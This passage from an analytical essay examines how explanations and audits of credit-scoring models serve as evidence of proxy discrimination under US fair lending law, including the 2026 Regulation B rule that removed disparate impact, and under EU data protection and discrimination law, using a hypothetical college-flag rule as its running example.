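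The sample also favors features that are easy to find. If a model uses a combination of inputs that no auditor thinks to test, there will be no case to publish. A list of variables or a direct test was enough in these audits, but it may not be enough for most models. Lenders may also use explanations to catch proxies before release, and outsiders would rarely hear about those successes.

The interviews by Black and colleagues cover some of this hidden work, but they have a similar bias. They included nobody from smaller lenders or state regulators, and *The Fair Lending Model* acknowledges that legal sensitivities and a wish to look good may have influenced the answers. A regulator could get a better picture by examining the models of lenders chosen at random, rather than in response to complaints.

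## What law and regulators require as evidence

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. For almost fifty years, Regulation B, which implements the act, covered both disparate treatment, in which a lender treats people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from the regulation with a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21.

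### From outcomes to reasons

Under the old official comment on the regulation, a practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender did not intend harm. The lender's defense was that the practice met a legitimate business need that it could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. The comment gave the example of a minimum income requirement that leads lenders to reject more women, which would probably be lawful if income is related to creditworthiness.

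Rule N is a requirement of that kind. Rules P and N both have an adverse impact ratio of 0.61, so under the old comment either lender might have had to justify its rule. The lender that uses income could have pointed to the link between income and repayment, while the lender that uses the college flag would have had to show that the flag predicts repayment too.

The new comment covers neutral criteria only if they work as proxies and the lender designed or applied them to help or harm people because of a protected characteristic. A ratio of 0.61 therefore no longer establishes a violation by itself, however weak the lender's justification. An investigator has to find out why the model refuses people, and then why the lender has a model that does so for that reason.

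Explanations can help with the first of these questions but not the second. Rule P could come about in several ways:

- A manager adds the flag in order to keep women out.
- A model learns the flag from the past decisions of loan officers who turned women away.
- A model picks up the flag because, by chance, graduates of those colleges often defaulted in a small sample.

The finished rule and every explanation of it are the same in each case. The refused woman with sufficient income gets −0.67 for the flag regardless of the manager's intent. Only the manager's conduct clearly falls under the new comment. The loan officers' decisions were themselves disparate treatment, but whether their intent can be attributed to a model that imitates them is an open question.

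Tests of the model can still provide circumstantial evidence of intention. If the flag doesn't help predict repayment among women or among men when each group is tested separately, the lender loses the most obvious innocent reason for choosing it. But this falls well short of proof, because a learning program can pick up a useless input without anyone choosing it. Emails, design documents and records of how the input got into the model are much better evidence.

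Proof that a lender knew a feature was a proxy may not be enough to show intentional discrimination. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the US Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts hiring preference for military veterans, nearly all of whom were men. Lawmakers knew how the preference would affect women, but the Court required proof that they had acted because of that effect and not merely in spite of it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, and courts might not apply the same standard to lenders. If they do, a lender could learn from its own audit that 95% of applicants with a particular flag are women, keep using the flag, and argue that it had another reason.

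That lender would at least have left a record for investigators to find, whereas a lender that never tests its model leaves none. A rule based on intention therefore gives lenders some reason not to test. Under disparate impact, a lender could be liable even if it did not know what its model was doing.

The CFPB declined to settle what evidence is enough to establish disparate treatment. When some commenters asked it to confirm that statistical imbalances alone are not enough, it replied that courts are best placed to decide. It also turned down requests to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' demographics to check their own compliance, because the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The rule does not forbid such testing.

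### The bureau's case and its critics

The bureau's argument rests mainly on the wording of the credit statute. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under statutes that refer to the consequences of an action. The employment statute, for example, covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics and has no such phrase. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, relied on congressional committee reports, which the bureau considers too weak to outweigh the text.

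It also argues that fear of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to consider race and sex when they design their policies, which the statute is supposed to prevent. This argument has some merit, since a lender that adjusts its model until approval rates converge across racial groups is considering race. But an auditor can use data on race or sex to examine a model without giving the model that data.

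Critics point out that another part of the Fair Housing Act, section 805 on home loans, has no phrase about consequences, yet the Supreme Court said in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims. The bureau answers that section 805 contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were unlawful, and that the credit statute has no equivalent. Critics also note that courts setting punitive damages under the credit statute must consider how far a violation "was intentional", which suggests that some violations are not. The bureau thinks this wording could refer to degrees of intention, such as recklessness.

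The CFPB has a serious case on the text alone. Its response is weaker to commenters who said that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB replies that proxies and pretexts remain unlawful, that disparate-impact liability burdens AI developers, and that Congress chose to leave any remaining gap. This may be legally right, but it doesn't help an investigator who has found a flag in a trained model but can't find anyone who put it there.

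Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organizations sued in Washington, D.C., on May 27. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell analysis that helps lenders find disparities, so they have a commercial stake in the outcome. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. It expects the losing side to appeal and says the Supreme Court may well agree with the bureau. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed the other suit on October 29, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

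Disparate-impact claims are still possible outside the credit statute. Mortgage lenders remain subject to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognized such claims in 2015, and several states recognize them in their own laws. A lender that used Rule P for both mortgages and personal loans could therefore face a federal disparate-impact claim over the mortgages, but a claim over the personal loans only under some states' laws.

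In its 2015 ruling, the Court held that a statistical disparity is not enough and that the plaintiff must identify a policy that causes it. An attribution can help by suggesting which input to examine, and rerunning the model with that input changed can test whether it is responsible. Under Rule P, for example, setting the flag to "no" for everyone closes the whole gap.

### Reasons for one refusal

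The 2026 rule left in place Regulation B's requirements for explaining refusals. A lender that refuses an application must either give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can request them. It may not give only the reason that the applicant failed to reach the required score. If a scoring system made the decision, the reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness would not be clear to the applicant.

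The official commentary suggests ways to choose the reasons. In one of them, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and cites the factors with the largest shortfalls. Everyone who passes Rule P has sufficient income and no flag, so the letters would cite:

| Reason in the letter | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| College only | 140 | 7 |
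| Income only | 90 | 147 |
| College and income | 60 | 3 |

The 237 people whose letters cite only income would learn nothing about the flag. The others would learn that their college counted against them, but not that nearly everyone with the flag is a woman. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted.

A regulator who had all 447 letters and knew each applicant's sex could see that the college appears in 69% of the women's letters and 6% of the men's. That difference would justify testing the flag directly, but it is visible only in the letters as a group, which no single applicant has.

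Letters would reveal much less about a model whose reliance is spread over many weak inputs. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. If 100 inputs that together reveal sex each contributed about 1% of the attribution, every letter could easily omit all of them and still meet the requirement.

The choice of method also matters more for complex models. Lenders may use any method that gives results substantially similar to those of the suggested methods. This standard suits a simple scorecard, but Blattner and Spiess found that SHAP-based tools often disagreed about which features drove a complex model's gap between groups. If the tools disagree as much about individual refusals, two lenders with identical models might send the same applicant different reasons. An applicant or regulator can check a stated reason by asking the lender to rerun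 the same file with that factor changed.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Bank supervisors also examine credit models, but mainly to check whether a bank can rely on them. On April 17, 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies withdrew the framework in force since 2011 and the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

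The new guidance is for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains that it covers AI models in general but not generative or agentic ones. It would therefore cover a set of decision trees that scores applicants, but not a language model that approves or refuses them. This exclusion matters because Arcuschin and colleagues found unmentioned influences in loan decisions made by language models.

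Even a thorough review of model risk might not catch a proxy. If a bank trains a model to imitate its past loan officers and the model learns Rule P, the model is accurate for that purpose. A reviewer would have to ask whether the purpose itself was lawful.

The OCC addressed AI more broadly on November 4 in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The term "super intelligence" covers the same technologies as "artificial intelligence", and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists credit decisions among the uses the framework covers. Under the framework, examiners should look more closely at uses with more serious consequences but should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. The framework sets no new expectations for banks. Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026)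 reports that it is not legally binding, although banks usually follow such guidance closely.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework ignores the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason. It also objected that the framework leaves banks to work out what AI means for fair lending. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models.

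Independent audits would add more than a new guarantee of explanations. Regulation B already entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, however the lender reached its decision, so the guarantee would mostly strengthen an existing duty. An independent auditor with access to the model could find out how it treats women and men as groups, which no refusal letter can show.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

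In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved.

Lenders often buy scores from another company, which can make it unclear who made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, after a bank refused a loan to a woman whom a German credit agency had scored. The agency argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, an applicant could be unable to find out how the score was calculated, because the bank would not know and the agency would not have to say.

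In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet this requirement. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

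That kind of information is close to a counterfactual explanation and has the same limit. Someone refused under Rule P for low income would learn nothing about the flag. The ruling lets people check and contest decisions about themselves, but it does not require the company to disclose how often the flag affects other people.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, due to apply from November 2026, entitles borrowers to a clear explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment and to human review. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it may add little for ordinary consumer loans.

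The AI Act's rules on testing could matter more for an audit. The Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and their developers must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. An exception lets them process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, for this purpose, but only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be good enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. Sex and age do not count as sensitive data under this rule, so testing Rule P for sex bias would not depend on the exception. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the reported date for credit scoring is now December 2027.

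### Proxies without intention

EU discrimination law does not require proof of intent. It distinguishes direct discrimination, which is less favorable treatment on a protected ground, from indirect discrimination, in which a neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage. A lender can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, but it generally cannot justify direct discrimination.

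A neutral-looking criterion can still count as direct discrimination. In *Dekker* (1990), an employer declined to hire a woman because she was pregnant. The Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused for that reason, and that the employer's liability did not depend on fault. The ruling applied even though many women are not pregnant, so a proxy does not have to cover the whole group.

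Weerts and colleagues propose a two-step test for applying this reasoning to algorithms. The input must be inextricably linked to the protected attribute, which is a strict form of proxy capacity, and the model must use it. Rule P clearly passes the second step but probably fails the first, because ten men have the flag. Without those men, only women could lose a loan because of the flag, and the case would look much more like *Dekker*. It seems odd for the result to depend on ten people out of 1,000, and the Court has not said how close to perfect a statistical proxy must be.

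Motive can still be one way to prove direct discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district, affecting Roma and non-Roma residents alike. The Court held that this would be direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept the practice for reasons related to ethnic origin.

EU law makes it easier to bring a case without access to the model. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. *Danfoss* (1989) concerned a pay system that employees could not understand. The European Court of Justice held that if women's average pay was lower than men's, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. If courts applied this to lending, a lender with an opaque model and a large gap in approvals between groups would have to produce evidence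 that the model did not discriminate.

### Which evidence answers which question

The same test can be decisive under one law and only a starting point under another:

| Legal question | Evidence that can answer it | What an explanation adds |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat otherwise identical applicants differently by sex? | the list of inputs, and decisions on files that differ only in sex | little, because the direct test is easy |
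| Did the lender intend a neutral input to work as a proxy? (US credit law) | internal documents, the history of the input, and any other reason for using it | a suspect input to ask about |
| Does a policy harm a group without justification? (US housing law, some state laws, and EU indirect discrimination) | approval rates by group, a rerun without the suspect input, repayment data, and alternative models | a likely cause of the gap |
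| Is an input inseparable from a protected group, and does the model use it? (EU direct discrimination) | data on who has the input, and a direct test of the model | a suspect input to test |
| Did a refused applicant receive the true reasons? | the applicant's file, rerun with the stated factors changed | the reasons themselves, which need checking |

Suppose an auditor proves that Rule P uses the flag, that 95% of the people with the flag are women, and that the flag does not help predict repayment. For a US mortgage, this would be a strong disparate-impact case. In the EU, it would probably establish indirect discrimination, since the lender could hardly call a useless input necessary. For a US personal loan in a state without its own disparate-impact law, the auditor would still have to show that someone at the lender meant the flag to disadvantage women, and more tests of the model could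 not show this.
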